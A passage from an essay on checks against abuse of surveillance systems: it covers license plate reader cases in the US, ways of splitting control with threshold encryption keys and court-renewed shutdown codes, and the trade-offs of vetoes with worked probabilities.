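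The same kind of software could also search officials' contracts, property and bank records for signs of bribery. China's Zero Trust system did some of this until local governments switched it off, so the body running such software would need a budget and a legal right to the data, neither of which the officials it watches could withdraw. Officials can most easily defeat an auditor by appointing a friend to the job, which would be harder if auditors came from another level of government or were chosen by the opposition.

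### Splitting control

Local consent has become a check on license plate readers in the United States. Tokson reports that more than 80 cities have cancelled their contracts or declined to renew them. Stanley (2026), in *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock*, warns that a city may gain little by switching to a competitor. Cancelling can also leave more crimes unsolved, and some research suggests that the readers reduce car theft.

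Police have found ways around legal limits on license plate readers. Vermont adopted strict rules more than a decade ago, and its police told the legislature that they no longer used the readers. Rose (2026), in *Vermont lawmakers tried to curb license plate surveillance*, found that they had run over 100 searches since 2023 to follow people who left the state, using a national network that the law didn't mention. After Florida removed cameras from state roads, police moved them to municipal and private land beside the highways, according to Rivers (2026), in *Florida Kicked Flock Cameras Off State Roads*. Federal immigration officers have had informal access to plate data despite state laws forbidding it, according to Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*.

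In May 2025 Texas officers searching for a woman who had had an abortion checked 83,000 cameras across the country, including some in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said her family feared for her life. Whatever the reason, no town in those states had a say in the search. A local vote can control which cameras a town installs, but little else if the pictures go into a shared database.

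Engineers can enforce a division of control by encrypting the data and splitting the key. Suppose five people each hold a part, and any three can unlock a record. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are corrupt is 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if one person holds the whole key. This calculation doesn't hold if the mayor appoints all five. An AI system trained to refuse unlawful orders could also hold part of the key, but only if the mayor didn't choose or configure it.

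A court could also have the power to shut the system down if the software stopped every month unless a judge entered a new code. The mayor could no longer keep it running just by ignoring a court order. The town would have to keep enough human officers to manage without the software, because otherwise no judge would dare to let it stop.

Every veto also protects criminals who can get someone to use it for them. If any of the five keyholders could block a search, an abusive search would require all five to be corrupt, a one-in-100,000 chance on the same assumptions. But there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one is corrupt and could block an investigation into a friend.

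The town could reduce this problem with different rules for residents and officials. Searching a resident's records would require several approvals. Any one of several independent agencies could open an investigation into an official, and nobody that official had appointed could close it. Federal prosecutors played roughly this role in Chicago's camera scandal. This would lead to more investigations of honest officials, some started by political rivals, so a jury or an independent judge would still have to decide guilt.
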